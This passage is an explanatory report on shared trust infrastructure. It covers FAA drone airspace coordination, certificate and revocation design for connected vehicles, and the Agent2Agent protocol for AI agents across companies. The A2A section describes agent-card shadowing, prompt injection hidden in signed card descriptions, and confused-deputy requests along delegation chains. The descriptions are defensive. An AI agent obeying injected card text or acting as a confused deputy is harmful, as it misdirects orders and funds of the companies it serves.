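The figures include no count of replans, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the 8,000 flights would have overlapped if the suppliers had not compared plans. Perhaps few would have, since 8,000 flights spread evenly over two areas and ten hours a day come to one every four to five minutes in each area. The FAA planned in 2023 to collect data on how suppliers resolve conflicts, so the count may well exist.

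Even if there were no conflicts in 8,000 flights, the true rate could be as high as about one conflict in 2,700 flights, at 95% confidence and assuming that flights are independent. The standard also defines a conflict as an overlap between two plans, so a count of zero would not show how often drones strayed from their blocks. The companies published no figure for that either.

The FAA's *UTM Field Test (UFT) Final Report* (2023) counts replans, although under staged conditions. Between July 2022 and April 2023, the FAA, NASA and six suppliers tested the standard with real and simulated drones. In the final round, the New York group flew 197 operations and the Virginia and Texas group flew 147.

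In Virginia and Texas, operators had to change ten flight plans after the system had accepted them, mainly because of temporary airspace restrictions or higher-priority flights. The system accepted most plans on the first attempt, though one took six. As many as six drones flew at once within 0.2 square miles there, a much heavier load on the system than a flight every few minutes.

Operators in the field test could see everyone else's plans on a screen, which helped them plan around each other. The FAA concluded that operators might be unable to keep resolving conflicts by hand as traffic became more complicated, and that automation could help. Wing and Flytrex have since automated this step, and their service has run for far longer than the test did. Neither set of results covers months of dense traffic.

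### Who may take part

In 2023, the FAA required every operator that wanted to join the Dallas scheme to hold an air carrier certificate or to have applied for an exemption from the rules on flying out of sight. They also had to share their plans, deviations and position data. Suppliers had to show that they complied with the F3548-21 standard, secure their messages and obtain FAA recognition.

According to the FAA's *UTM Key Site Operational Evaluation Operator Consortium Listening Session* (2023), a supplier signs a memorandum with the FAA and completes an evaluation matrix, and the FAA then recognises the supplier, with any applicable limitations. The FAA confined the flights to uncontrolled airspace up to 400 feet and wanted little exposure to densely populated areas, airport approaches or low-flying helicopters.

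Part of the vetting is automated. In the field test, each supplier ran the InterUSS test suite on its own software, and groups of suppliers could run it jointly to check whether their systems worked together. CANSO, which represents organisations that run air traffic control, points out in *2024 uncrewed operations have arrived* (2024) that authorities can use the same suite to admit suppliers and then monitor them continuously.

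The tests can show that a supplier's software handles a missing version number correctly, but not that an operator files honest plans. The position reports come from the operator's own drone, and its own supplier usually judges whether the drone is on course. ASTM also provides for a service that tracks how well an operator keeps to its plans over time and notifies the operator if it falls short. This would catch an operator that reserves blocks of airspace that are too small, but one that reserves far more space than it needs would have a perfect record. In the field test, the FAA listed this service among the parts of the standard that still had implementation gaps.

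Some evidence does not depend on the operator's supplier. In the field test, some drones broadcast an identification signal, which authorised users such as police officers could match with FAA records through a prototype service. The FAA also tested a way to retrieve past flight data from suppliers. After an incident, the two methods together could help establish whose drone was where.

The FAA can also exclude a company. An operator must maintain and comply with its exemption, and it cannot legally make these deliveries without one. In this respect, the scheme resembles the Champagne fairs as Edwards and Ogilvie describe them, where a public authority enforced the rules.

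Suppliers also need access tokens from an authorisation server before they can exchange data. During the field test in Virginia, Wing operated drones and also provided both this server and a DSS, so its competitors relied on Wing's software for access. For Dallas, the FAA tasked NASA with ensuring that both services were in place.

A supplier might even hold up its rivals by not answering them. B's supplier needs the exact blocks and version numbers from A's supplier, and without them B cannot file a plan near A's flights in the normal way. Someone has to decide when an unresponsive supplier counts as out of service, which the FAA calls availability arbitration. The field test found gaps in this too.

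### More companies and more flights

By January 2026, the scheme had 17 service suppliers and operators. By sharing one standard, they avoid up to 136 separate technical agreements, one for each possible pair. The actual number is lower because operators exchange plans through suppliers, not directly with one another. Suppliers still contact each other one to one, but only when their flights come close or they have asked for updates about an area.

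More flights could cause trouble sooner than more companies. In the example, B's supplier had to start again because A2 arrived while it was planning. If planning takes two seconds and other filings for the same cells arrive at random, about 3% of attempts fail when there is one filing a minute. With one a second, about 86% fail, and a plan needs about seven attempts on average. Faster planning and smaller cells would both reduce failures.

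Unmanned Airspace reports that participants at a 2026 InterUSS workshop discussed load tests for the DSS and a new way of keeping its copies in agreement. They hope the new method will handle more traffic and be simpler to run. At thirteen flights an hour, as in Little Elm and Wylie, failed attempts of this kind would be very rare.

### First come, first served

B gave way in the example because A had filed first. A regulator can rank some flights above others, such as police flights above parcel deliveries, and lower-ranked flights must then plan around higher-ranked ones. The regulator also decides whether flights of equal rank may overlap. If so, the suppliers notify both sides; otherwise, the earlier plan has priority.

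This rule is simple and needs no arbitrator, but it favours companies that can plan early. A company that schedules parcels in the morning will usually file before one that delivers hot meals within minutes of an order. Companies also face no penalty for booking more time than they need. If A needs the corner for one minute but reserves it for ten, it shuts B out for ten times as long as necessary.

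ASTM intends suppliers to keep blocks as small as the safety target allows, but its 2021 standard has no fairness requirements and only makes suppliers log information that could help in writing them later. ASTM (2023) began work in February 2023 on a revision meant to cover pre-emption, negotiation and fairness. Participants in the FAA's field test also wanted suppliers to be able to negotiate. The Dallas service still used the 2021 version in early 2026.

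Wing and Flytrex fly over the same suburbs every day, so if one reserves more airspace than it needs, the other can do the same, and both lose flights. The threat of retaliation would be a weaker deterrent with many companies in one area, and somebody would then have to read the logs and act on them.

### Aircraft outside the system

The standard separates drones only from other drones whose operators file plans. A crewed aircraft appears in the system only if an authorised body reserves a block of airspace for it. When the FAA planned the Dallas scheme, it assumed existing pipeline inspection flights would not take part and told companies to allow for heliports, air ambulances and model aircraft clubs.

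ASTM estimates that comparing plans in advance makes mid-air collisions 100 to 1,000 times less likely. The estimate comes from a safety model and depends mainly on how many operators take part and how often drones leave the airspace in their plans. If one drone in ten files no plan and drones encounter each other at random, about a tenth of a participating drone's potential collisions are with drones that have no plan to compare, so its risk falls at most tenfold. By the same reasoning, a hundredfold reduction, the low end of ASTM's range, requires at least 99 drones in 100 to take part.

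The FAA has so far allowed flights beyond the pilot's sight through individual exemptions. Its proposed Part 108 would replace these with general rules for both the flights and the outside services that support them (Ray, 2026, *FAA Invites Fresh Input On Expansive Drone Rule*). The proposal would also make many crewed aircraft give way to drones. Crewed aircraft would not have to give way if they were broadcasting their position, taking off or landing at an airport or heliport, or flying in the controlled airspace around busier airports or over the most densely populated areas.

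More than half of the first-round comments concerned these right-of-way rules, according to AVweb's *FAA Reopens Part 108 Comment Period on BVLOS Rule* (2026). The FAA then accepted more comments until 11 February 2026, partly on devices that would make crewed aircraft electronically visible to drones.

The FAA had until 7 December 2026 to issue the final rule. By 3 December it had not done so, and a White House office had been reviewing the rule since 10 July (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). Service suppliers therefore still had only the proposed rule to prepare for.

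FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules* (2026) quotes Pete Meachum, chief of staff at the Transportation Department, who expected the final rule to stay close to the public version. He attributed part of the delay to the transportation secretary's concern about tying the rules to one technology, and said the secretary did not want to protect incumbents. Naming F3548-21 in the rule would keep all suppliers on one system, including its first-come priority. If the rule set only performance targets, there would be room for better designs, but two suppliers could meet those targets with systems that do not show each other's flights.

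## Certificates for connected vehicles

Unlike drone operators, who can compare flight plans before take-off, drivers don't file their routes. When a car on a motorway receives a warning that a vehicle further ahead is braking hard, its software has a fraction of a second to decide whether to trust the warning. The two vehicles have probably never exchanged a message before.

Vehicles with the necessary radio broadcast a safety message up to ten times a second, giving the time and their position, speed and recent path. The sender signs each message and receivers check the signature, so someone with only a radio transmitter cannot fake messages from a nonexistent car. But if each car had only one certificate, its signatures would let anyone with receivers at a few junctions follow it across town. Most private cars have one registered owner, so tracking a car could reveal where that person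 goes.

Strangers must therefore be able to verify that a car is genuine without being able to recognise it later, and someone must still be able to exclude it if it sends false warnings. The leading US design for this is the Security Credential Management System (SCMS), which a consortium of carmakers developed under an agreement with the US Department of Transportation. *A Security Credential Management System for V2X Communications* (Brecht, Therriault and colleagues, 2018) describes how it works. V2X stands for "vehicle-to-everything".

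### Enrolment and weekly certificates

A car's radio unit is first enrolled in a secure setting. An enrolment authority receives confirmation that the unit belongs to a certified model and issues it an enrolment certificate. The unit uses this certificate to identify itself when it requests other certificates, and does not show it to other cars. It also receives the trust anchors' certificates, which it needs to check other cars' messages.

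Other cars see a car's pseudonym certificates, which contain no name, number plate or other real-world identifier. In an early US trial, each certificate was valid for its own five-minute slot, so a car would need 105,120 certificates a year. More than 95% of them would go unused, since the average American commutes for less than an hour a day.

The SCMS instead gives each car at least 20 certificates that are all valid for the same week, and the car switches between them, for instance every five minutes. At 20 a week, each car needs 1,040 certificates a year, and a fleet of 300 million needs about 312 billion. The largest certificate system that Brecht and colleagues knew of, for payment cards, issued fewer than ten billion a year. According to *Pseudonym Scheme Based on Hybrid Certificates for Security Credential Management System* (2026), current deployments mostly follow the settings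 of the US proof of concept.

A car that changes certificates every five minutes runs out of new ones after 100 minutes of driving and has to reuse old ones. An eavesdropper can then link some of the car's trips within that week, but can't link them to trips in other weeks. Anyone who extracts the keys from one car can pose as 20 cars at once, which is a small Sybil attack. Issuing more certificates per week would improve privacy but let such an attacker pose as more cars.

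### Dividing the knowledge

The organisations that issue certificates could track cars much more easily than an eavesdropper, so the SCMS divides the work among them. A car sends its request through a proxy that hides its network address. A registration authority checks the enrolment certificate, splits the request into one request per certificate and shuffles these with requests from other cars. The proof of concept shuffled 10,000 requests or a day's worth, whichever came first. A pseudonym authority then creates each certificate and encrypts it so that only the car can read it. Two linkage authorities supply numbers for revoking the certificates later, and a misbehaviour authority decides which cars to exclude.

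| Organisation | What it knows | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy | The car's network address | The contents of the request |
| Registration authority | The car's enrolment certificate | The finished pseudonym certificates |
| Pseudonym authority | The finished pseudonym certificates | Which car they go to, and which belong together |
| Each linkage authority | Half of the information that links a car's certificates | The other half |
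| Misbehaviour authority | Reports about suspicious messages | The identity of the car that sent them |

At least two of these organisations have to collude to track a car. Cryptography cannot stop them from comparing databases, so the design requires separate organisations to run certain parts, such as the registration and pseudonym authorities.

The system also doesn't prevent tracking by someone with receivers everywhere, who could follow the positions in the messages. 5GAA's *Privacy by Design Aspects of C-V2X* (2020), a white paper from an industry association, reviews tracking by outsiders and insiders and finds that some privacy risks remain unresolved.

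### One request for thousands of keys

Each certificate needs its own pair of keys. A three-year supply is 3,120 pairs, which is a lot for a car to generate and upload over a poor connection. A method called butterfly key expansion lets the car make a single short request instead.

The method uses elliptic curves, on which a public key is a fixed point G multiplied by a private number. The car picks a private number a and calculates A = aG. Today's computers cannot work back from A to a. The car sends A to the registration authority with a function f that produces a sequence of random-looking numbers. For certificate number i, the registration authority calculates

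B_i = A + f(i)G.

The pseudonym authority adds a random number c_i of its own, and the public key in the certificate becomes

P_i = B_i + c_iG.

It sends c_i to the car in encrypted form, and the car calculates the matching private key, a + f(i) + c_i.

Suppose a is 5, f(1) is 12 and c_1 is 7. The registration authority turns 5G into 17G, and the pseudonym authority turns 17G into 24G. The car knows that its private key is 24. The registration authority doesn't know the 7, so it cannot recognise 24G when the car uses it on the road. The pseudonym authority sees 17G but not the 5G it came from. Neither knows the 5, so neither can sign messages as the car. The numbers used in practice have up to 78 digits, so they can't be found by trial and error.

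In the same request, the car sends a second key and function for generating the keys that encrypt its certificates. The registration authority can then keep preparing weekly batches of certificates, which the car downloads when it has a connection. Cars may go up to 18 months without downloading any, according to a University of Virginia fact sheet.

A sufficiently large quantum computer could work back from the public key A to the private key a. To prepare for this, *Pseudonym Scheme Based on Hybrid Certificates for Security Credential Management System* proposes replacing butterfly keys with a method that sends the car's new public keys to the pseudonym authority under quantum-resistant encryption.

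### Revoking a car

Suppose a faulty unit reports that its car is three metres to the left of its true position. Oncoming cars receive warnings of a collision that never happens. Their software stores the messages and sends the misbehaviour authority encrypted reports that include the suspicious messages, the certificates that came with them and a certificate of the reporting car. The registration authority shuffles these reports so that the misbehaviour authority cannot reconstruct the reporters' routes.

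The faulty car keeps changing certificates, so the reports may concern several that look unrelated. The misbehaviour authority gets the encrypted linkage numbers behind them from the pseudonym authority and asks one of the linkage authorities whether they belong to the same car. The linkage authority can answer with a plain yes or no. If the misbehaviour authority decides to revoke the car, four steps follow:

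1. The pseudonym authority looks up the request behind one of the certificates and names the registration authority that sent it.
2. The registration authority blocks the car's enrolment certificate, so the car gets no new certificates. It gives the misbehaviour authority references to the linkage records, but not the enrolment certificate.
3. Each linkage authority uses its reference to find the car's secret seed for the current week, and hands it over.
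4. The misbehaviour authority publishes both seeds on a signed revocation list, which other cars download.

Other cars can recognise all the revoked car's certificates from these two seeds. Each linkage authority starts with a random seed for every car and derives each week's seed from the one before:

s(i) = H(s(i − 1)).

H is a hash function, which is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse. Leaving out some details, certificate number j in week i carries the linkage value

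v(i, j) = E(s₁(i), j) ⊕ E(s₂(i), j),

where s₁ and s₂ are the two authorities' seeds, E encrypts j with the seed as the key, and ⊕ combines the two results bit by bit. Without the seeds, the linkage values on a car's certificates look unrelated. Anyone with both seeds can calculate all 20 values for this week and every later week. A receiving car can do this in advance and ignore any message whose certificate carries one of them.

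Nobody can calculate the values for earlier weeks, so the list doesn't reveal where the car has been. From then on, however, anyone can link the car's certificates, even if its owner has done nothing wrong and the unit is merely faulty.

### The size of the list

Each seed is 16 bytes long, and each linkage authority has a 4-byte identifier. An entry with two of each takes 40 bytes, so a list of 10,000 revoked cars takes 400 KB, which matches the figure Brecht and colleagues give. If the list instead held an 8-byte identifier for every certificate, a car with a three-year supply would take up about 25 KB, and 10,000 cars about 250 MB.

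The list still grows in proportion to the number of revoked cars. The designers assume that every car has room for at least 10,000 entries, enough to cover only one car in 30,000 in a fleet of 300 million. If authorities had to revoke one car in a hundred, the list would have three million entries and take up 120 MB. The designers therefore suggest marking entries by place or severity, so that cars with little storage keep only the most relevant ones. But a revoked car that travels far from home might then meet cars that have not stored its entry.

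The list also takes time to spread, and a car keeps accepting the revoked car's messages until it has the new list. Cars could pass the list to each other as they drive by. In one simulation the designers cite, a single roadside unit supplied all of Zurich within a few hours.

A system would not need a revocation list if cars had only a few days' worth of certificates and misbehaving cars could not get more. This would require frequent connections, which the designers did not want to assume in 2018. A USDOT training course, *Introduction to Security Credential Management System (SCMS)*, also lists regular internet access among the main challenges of deployment, along with deciding which devices should lose their certificates.

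### False messages with valid signatures

A USDOT overview separates three requirements: a message must come from a legitimate device, nobody must have altered it on the way, and someone must detect and remove misbehaving units. Certificates and signatures deal with the first two, but a car with a broken satellite receiver still puts a valid signature on the wrong position. So does a car whose owner has tampered with the unit to make other drivers move aside.

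Receivers can check whether a message is plausible, but the SCMS design leaves the detection methods to further research. Researchers often test such methods on VeReMi, a public collection of simulated traffic messages with labels that show which are false. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Misbehavior Detection Under Partially Observable V2X Data* (2026) uses it to test detection of five kinds of misbehaviour: repeating one fixed position, reporting the car's true position with a constant offset, broadcasting random positions, broadcasting random speeds, and sending correct messages too late.

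Random false positions should be fairly easy to spot, because the car would appear to jump between messages. A constant shift is harder to spot, since the false path is as smooth as the real one. The receiver has to compare the reported positions with another source, such as its own camera or the observations of neighbouring cars.

On real roads, even a very low error rate could put more honest cars than misbehaving ones on the revocation list. Suppose that 10,000 of 300 million cars misbehave and the misbehaviour authority catches them all, but also revokes one honest car in 10,000 by mistake. That adds about 30,000 honest cars, so three quarters of the entries are wrong and the list is four times as long as some cars can store. To keep the wrong entries down to a tenth, the authority could revoke at most one honest car in 270,000. Mistakes are also hard to correct, because a revoked unit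 has to go through enrolment again.

Requiring several reports before revoking a car's certificates would reduce accidental errors. But an attacker with the keys of one car could use its 20 certificates to file 20 reports against an honest neighbour. The misbehaviour authority could in principle ask a linkage authority whether the reports all came from the same car, although this would not expose several compromised cars working together.

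The harm a false message does depends on what the receiving car does with it. In the risk assessment behind the SCMS, messages could only trigger a warning to the driver. The assessment concluded that attacks on the system would not make collisions more likely than they would be without it, and that the main risk was drivers switching it off after too many false alarms. This reasoning no longer holds if messages can make a car brake by itself. Kapsch TrafficCom (2026), which makes tolling and traffic equipment, announced a February 2026 demonstration in which an autonomous car would use V2X messages to brake for a test dummy coming out of a blind corner.

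*Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions* (2026) addresses this with a framework that simulates attacks and records each vehicle's true state, the messages it sends and receives, its software's decisions, the resulting commands and the effects on traffic. Missing a few false messages may do little harm if the car also relies on its own sensors, which tests that only count detection errors cannot show.

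### Who approves the root authorities

In the SCMS, a small group of electors decides which root authorities cars accept as trust anchors. They vote by signing a ballot, and cars accept a new root if enough of them have signed. With three electors and a quorum of two, if one elector's key leaks, the other two can replace that elector without recalling any cars. *Performance Analysis of Security Certificate Management System in Vehicle-to-Everything (V2X)* (2023) describes a similar arrangement in which electors sign a list of trusted roots.

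Europe also uses a list, but one policy authority decides who is on it. Slides by van der Linden (2021) show separate roots for the EU, member states, carmakers and other organisations. According to Keyfactor's *C-ITS ECA Overview*, the policy authority approves or removes roots, and a trust list manager signs the resulting European Certificate Trust List. The European Commission hosts the trust list manager at its site in Ispra, Italy (European Commission, 2020).

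The list lets vehicles and roadside equipment under different roots trust each other. Each root needs one approval instead of an agreement with every other root. A presentation by Füreder (2025) shows the list connecting Volkswagen's certificate system with the EU root.

A carmaker can therefore run its own root, but depends on the policy authority to keep that root on the list. Removing a root would cut off all the cars that got their certificates through it. In the US design, only a quorum of electors can remove a root, and the affected cars then have to enrol again under another root before others can trust them.

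### Deployment in 2026

Neither system is yet in general use between private cars. One reason is that the first buyers get little benefit, because a warning requires both cars to have the equipment. If cars meet at random, both have it in one encounter in 625 when 4% of cars are equipped, and in one in four when 50% are.

In the first half of 2026, 344,000 new passenger cars in China, or 4.03%, had C-V2X equipment, according to 范 (2026) in *未来车辆将被强制安装C-V2X*, a report for a Chinese business newspaper. Some carmakers there do not want to pay for the equipment unless they have to, because they think features such as large screens sell more cars.

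Making the equipment compulsory would solve this problem. USDOT proposed this for new light vehicles in January 2017 but withdrew the proposal in 2023. In March 2019, the European Commission adopted rules for deploying connected-vehicle services, but the member states rejected them that July. India plans to require the equipment in all motor vehicles, including two-wheelers, from October 2028. According to 范, it would be the first country to do so on a large scale.

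A change of radio technology also caused delays. The SCMS designers expected cars to use a short-range radio related to Wi-Fi, but the US has since moved to a radio based on mobile phone technology, and the two kinds cannot receive each other's messages. New US radio rules took effect in February 2025. The first roadside unit was certified under them almost a year later, according to its manufacturer, Kapsch TrafficCom (2026). Road agencies no longer need an experimental licence, but they still need a licence for each site.

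US deployment has made more progress at the roadside. In April 2026, the security company OmniTrust (2026) announced a project covering 750 intersections around Phoenix, with credentials based on the SCMS. One of its first uses is to give authorised vehicles priority at traffic lights. Those vehicles have to identify themselves, so they don't need pseudonym certificates for this. The announcement describes plans and gives no results.

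The European Commission says the website where it publishes the trust list is still being piloted. Majala, Kilpiö and colleagues (2025) studied what Finland would need to move beyond pilots, in a report commissioned by the country's transport agency, *The implementation model and deployment requirements of the C-ITS system in Finland*. They found no commercial products for the central servers that fully met the European security and certificate policies. They also found it unclear on what legal grounds operators could process the personal data in cars' messages, so they recommended starting with messages from the roadside to cars, which contain no personal data.

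## Agents of two companies working on one task: the Agent2Agent protocol

Two companies' agents may work on a task for days, exchanging questions and documents and bringing in other companies. Developers used to have to write custom code to connect each pair of agents that ran on different software. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) gives agents a common way to describe themselves, accept tasks and return results.

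### Origin and use

Google announced A2A in April 2025 with more than 50 partners. That June it handed the protocol to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. According to Google, the A2A project's other founding companies were Amazon Web Services, Cisco, Microsoft, Salesforce, SAP and ServiceNow. IBM merged its own protocol into A2A in August, and the first stable version, 1.0, came out in March 2026.

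In August 2026, the A2A project moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, which the Linux Foundation directs. The Agentic AI Foundation also hosts the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools and databases. *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (Rijo, 2026) lists 1.0.1 as the stable version in November, with 1.1 close to release. A2A has no central operator. Companies run their own agents, and no authority decides who may take part, whereas the FAA does so for drones.

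The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) reports that more than 150 organisations supported the protocol in April 2026, and that it was in production use in supply chains, finance, insurance and IT operations. But a company can support A2A by building it into a product, even if none of its own agents work with another company's. The project's August announcement, *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026), repeats the claim of production use but doesn't give the number of tasks or of companies that exchange them. Its examples include ServiceNow, Salesforce, Atlassian and SAP, which use A2A to connect workflows across their products. A customer that connects two vendors' products may still govern both agents itself, so the connection doesn't necessarily involve trust between companies.

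The catalogue *A2A Agent Cards Across the API Economy* counts the files in which companies describe their agents. In September 2026, it listed 421 providers of online services with such a file at the standard address, and 258 of these files conformed to version 1.0. These figures do not show how much work companies exchange over A2A, because a company can publish a file without any other company's agent ever using the agent it describes.

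### One exchange

Suppose the manufacturer wants a quotation for 5,000 bearings from Acme Bearings. A2A doesn't define how to search for unknown suppliers, but the manufacturer already knows Acme's web address. Its agent fetches Acme's Agent Card, a structured text file, from acme.example/.well-known/agent-card.json. A shortened card might look like this:

| Field | Acme's entry | What it tells the manufacturer |
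|---|---|---|
| name, description | Acme Sales Agent, quotes for ball bearings | How Acme describes the agent |
| provider | Acme Bearings | Nothing by itself, since anyone can enter this name |
| supportedInterfaces | agents.acme.example, JSON-RPC, version 1.0 | Where to send requests and in what format |
| capabilities | Push notifications | Which optional features Acme promises to support |
| securitySchemes, securityRequirements | OAuth 2.0 | How to log in, but not how well Acme protects data |
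| skills | Quote a price and delivery date | What Acme claims the agent can do, but not how well |
| signatures | One signature, made with "key-1" | Which key signed the card, and that nobody has changed it since |

The provider, security and signature fields are optional, according to specification.website's *A2A agent cards*, so a valid card may not name the company behind the agent. If the manufacturer's agent fetches the card over a secure connection, the website's certificate shows that the card came from whoever controls acme.example, but the manufacturer still has to know that acme.example is Acme's real address.

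The manufacturer's agent then picks the first interface on the card that it can use, and logs in. The card specifies which kind of login to use, but the agent has to get its credentials outside the protocol, as Tyk's *A2A security* explains. For instance, Acme's staff might register the manufacturer as a customer and issue its agent a credential. A manufacturer with 200 suppliers might therefore need 200 registrations, unless the suppliers accept credentials from a common issuer.

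Next, the manufacturer's agent sends a message, which can contain text, files or structured data. Acme's agent can answer directly or open a task with its own ID. If it opens a task and finds that the request doesn't name a destination, it sets the task to INPUT_REQUIRED and waits for the manufacturer's agent to supply an address. Acme's agent then finishes the quotation, attaches it to the task as an "artifact" and sets the task to COMPLETED. A task can also end as FAILED, CANCELED or REJECTED. A task that has ended accepts no more messages, so a follow-up request needs a new task.

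The manufacturer's agent can get updates by keeping a connection open, checking back from time to time, or having Acme's agent send them to a web address. Acme's agent may send the same update twice, because the protocol requires at least one delivery attempt and allows duplicates. The manufacturer's software therefore has to recognise repeats, or it could, for example, pay twice after receiving two COMPLETED notices for the same task. Payments run through separate protocols.

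Ghumare (2026) explains in *A2A v1.0*, a two-part guide for developers, that A2A treats the other agent as opaque. The manufacturer sees the task's progress and results, but not the model, tools or plan behind them. Companies can therefore work together without opening their internal systems. But a COMPLETED status shows only that Acme's agent has closed the task, and the manufacturer can't tell whether Acme's delivery date came from a production schedule or was made up by a language model.

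Acme also has to keep its customers' tasks apart. Ghumare advises that knowing a task's ID should not be enough to read it. The server should also return the same response whether a task is hidden or doesn't exist. Otherwise, a rival could guess IDs to find out which ones are real.

### What a signature adds to the card

A signature lets the manufacturer check a card that didn't come directly from Acme's website, such as an old copy or one from a directory. Acme's software puts the card into a standard form, with fixed rules for spacing and the order of fields, and then signs it. The manufacturer's software puts its copy into the same form before checking the signature. Otherwise, a harmless extra space would make the check fail.

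Checking the card's signature protects against what the security firm Palo Alto Networks calls shadowing, in which an attacker copies a trusted card and changes only the address for requests. The manufacturer's agent would then send its orders to the attacker. If Acme signed the original card, the changed address makes the signature check fail.

But the attacker could remove Acme's signature and leave the card unsigned or sign it with another key. Signatures are optional, and *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* points out that operators have to decide for themselves which signers to accept, where to get the signers' keys and what to do when someone revokes a key. If the manufacturer's software accepts unsigned cards, or fetches the key from whatever address the card supplies, it can accept the attacker's version.

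The Linux Foundation describes signed cards as "cryptographic identity verification". Ghumare more cautiously says that signing protects a card's integrity but doesn't establish identity. That seems right, because the manufacturer still has to confirm that the key belongs to Acme and decide whether to deal with Acme. Hu and Rong add that the claims on a signed card remain unverified, so a card that Acme really did sign can still exaggerate the skills it lists.

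A supplier can also put a prompt injection in the descriptions or sample requests of a card it signs, and the client's language model may read it. Palo Alto Networks calls this context poisoning. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, listed forged cards and weak server identity among its main concerns in its analysis of A2A. Threat analyses like these describe how an attack could work but don't measure how often it succeeds against agents in use.

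### Delegation from A to B to C

Suppose the manufacturer, company A, accepts the quotation and agrees to pay for transport. Acme, company B, then asks the agent of a carrier, company C, to collect the bearings and charge A's freight account. C needs to know that A allowed this. But B shouldn't be able to pass on all of A's authority, or even all of its own.

| Agent | What it may do with A's money | Limit | Further delegation |
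|---|---|---|---|
| A's | Buy bearings and transport | $20,000 | Two steps |
| B's | Book transport for this order | $500 | One step |
| C's | Charge for one pallet | $380 | None |

At each step, an agent should pass on only the authority the next one needs, and never more than it holds. If A's agent gave B its own access token (a credential for using a service) and B forwarded it, C could spend up to $20,000. In a token exchange, B's agent instead presents its token to an authorisation server, which checks the request and issues a new token for C, valid only for this shipment and up to $380.

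The new token can also carry the history of the request. One field names the principal, A's purchasing department, and others list A's agent and B's agent in order. A signature on each step stops B from removing an agent from the list or raising the limit. C can check the signatures if it has the issuers' public keys and accepts those issuers.

This history helps C detect a "confused deputy", an agent that someone tricks into using its own powers on their behalf. B may have permission to redirect any of its customers' pallets. If A's agent persuades B's agent to redirect another customer's pallet, and C sees only B's name, the request looks normal. With the full chain, C can see that the request came from A and refuse it.

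Approval requests can travel back up the chain. If C's agent needs permission for an extra charge, it sets its task to AUTH_REQUIRED. B's agent can then do the same with its own task, passing the request to A. Ghumare notes that this status grants no permission by itself, and that approval for one interruption shouldn't carry over to later messages. The approver should also send any credential directly to the agent that asked for it, because every agent in the chain can read the messages passed along it.

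### What C learns about A

From the full chain, C learns who the principal is, which agents passed on the request and what limits apply, but not what instructions A's staff gave their agent or whether the agent followed them. C could therefore receive a valid token for a shipment that nobody at A wanted.

The chain also shows C who B's customers are, which B may prefer to keep secret. If the principal is a private person, the chain can reveal much more. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, gives the example of someone whose agent looks for a flight that fits a medical condition and gets them to a job interview they are keeping secret from their employer. She worries that services could use shared identifiers to connect one person's activities in different places.

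Flanagan notes that C can check an agent's authority without knowing who granted it. A could put a random reference in each token and keep a private record of the person behind it. C would then know that A had authorised the charge, but would depend on A to name the person if there was a dispute. A could also use a new reference for each task, much as cars change their pseudonym certificates, to make tasks harder to link.

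### Work on a common standard

*A Trust and Authentication Framework for Cross-Domain Agent-to-Agent Communications* (King, Ramdhany and Liu, 2026) is a proposal for handling such chains. It appeared in March 2026 at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. The draft sets out requirements for agents in different "trust domains", such as two companies with their own rules and credential issuers, and applies to any agent protocol, including A2A.

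Each company would run a gateway that checks messages to and from other companies. Both sides must authenticate each other before exchanging sensitive data, and each agent must prove that it holds the private key for its credential. When an agent acts for someone, its credentials must name the agent and the principal separately. Later recipients must be able to check the whole chain of delegation, including any limits on purpose and on delegating further.

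In their draft, King and colleagues recommend credentials that last hours or days and access tokens that last minutes to hours, so that a stolen one soon becomes useless. Issuers must still be able to revoke credentials in an emergency. For lower-risk uses, the draft allows recipients to refresh their revocation data only once an hour, so they could keep accepting a revoked credential for almost that long. If a recipient can't reach the revocation service, it must either reject valid requests or accept some that it should refuse. The draft suggests rejecting requests where the stakes are high.

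Companies must also log security decisions, including the time, the agent, its principal and the chain behind the request. They should be able to detect later changes to the logs.

This would give A, B and C a common set of controls, but not yet a working connection. King and colleagues leave the exact format of delegation chains to a later version, so two companies could follow the draft and still be unable to read each other's tokens. They also expect companies to agree in advance which issuers to trust. If C accepts B's issuer but not A's, it has to rely on B's account of what A authorised. To avoid this, companies would again need a separate agreement for every pair, or a shared issuer, which would be another hub.

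The draft was due to expire on 16 September 2026 unless a new version replaced it, and the IETF regards all such drafts as work in progress. Several groups discussed related problems at the IETF's November meeting in San Francisco. According to Flanagan, one joint session discussed whether an identifier should refer to a piece of software or one running copy of it. This matters when an agent creates a sub-agent for part of a task, because the two may run the same software but need different permissions. Another session, on delegation and tracing, was a "Birds of a Feather" meeting, a format the IETF often uses to consider starting new work. Flanagan suspects that deciding when to use these mechanisms, and what information to send through them, will be at least as hard as developing them.

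### Errors over several handoffs

The work can go wrong even if every token is valid. A task that goes from A to B to C and back has four handoffs, two for the requests and two for the results. If each handoff is right 99% of the time and errors are independent, all four are right about 96% of the time (0.99⁴). With ten handoffs, this falls to about 90%, and with a hundred, to about 37%.

For all ten handoffs to be right 99% of the time, each would have to be right about 99.9% of the time. A check after each handoff that catches nine errors in ten has the same effect, if the companies can correct the errors it finds. Catching and correcting an error should be feasible when an address is missing, but it is much harder when both companies' software accepts a message and interprets it differently.

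Within one company, a manager can require both teams to use the same check. Reid and colleagues point out that organisations in a federated system lose this control over the whole system, and that misaligned incentives create new failures. For example, B may gain from an ambiguous term that costs A money. The companies therefore have to agree on remedies, preferably before the first order.

### The same word with two meanings

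The two readings of "delivery date" can cause a costly delay. Suppose A asks for delivery on 14 March, meaning arrival, but B's software treats that as the dispatch date. If transport takes three days, A's production line may stand idle until 17 March.

A2A standardises the form of a message but leaves its business meaning to the companies, so their agents can interpret the same message differently. Ghumare notes that the protocol has no common definitions for skills either, only names, tags and examples. Even the protocol's own COMPLETED status can be misread. Company B's agent might mark an order COMPLETED when the lorry leaves, while company A's software takes the status as proof of arrival and releases the payment.

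The contract can define such terms. International trade already has standard definitions, called Incoterms, for the point at which a seller has delivered. The agents can then send the agreed code, date, time zone and unit as structured data instead of in a sentence. But the contract covers only the differences someone thought of, and a language model can still put the wrong date in a well-defined field.

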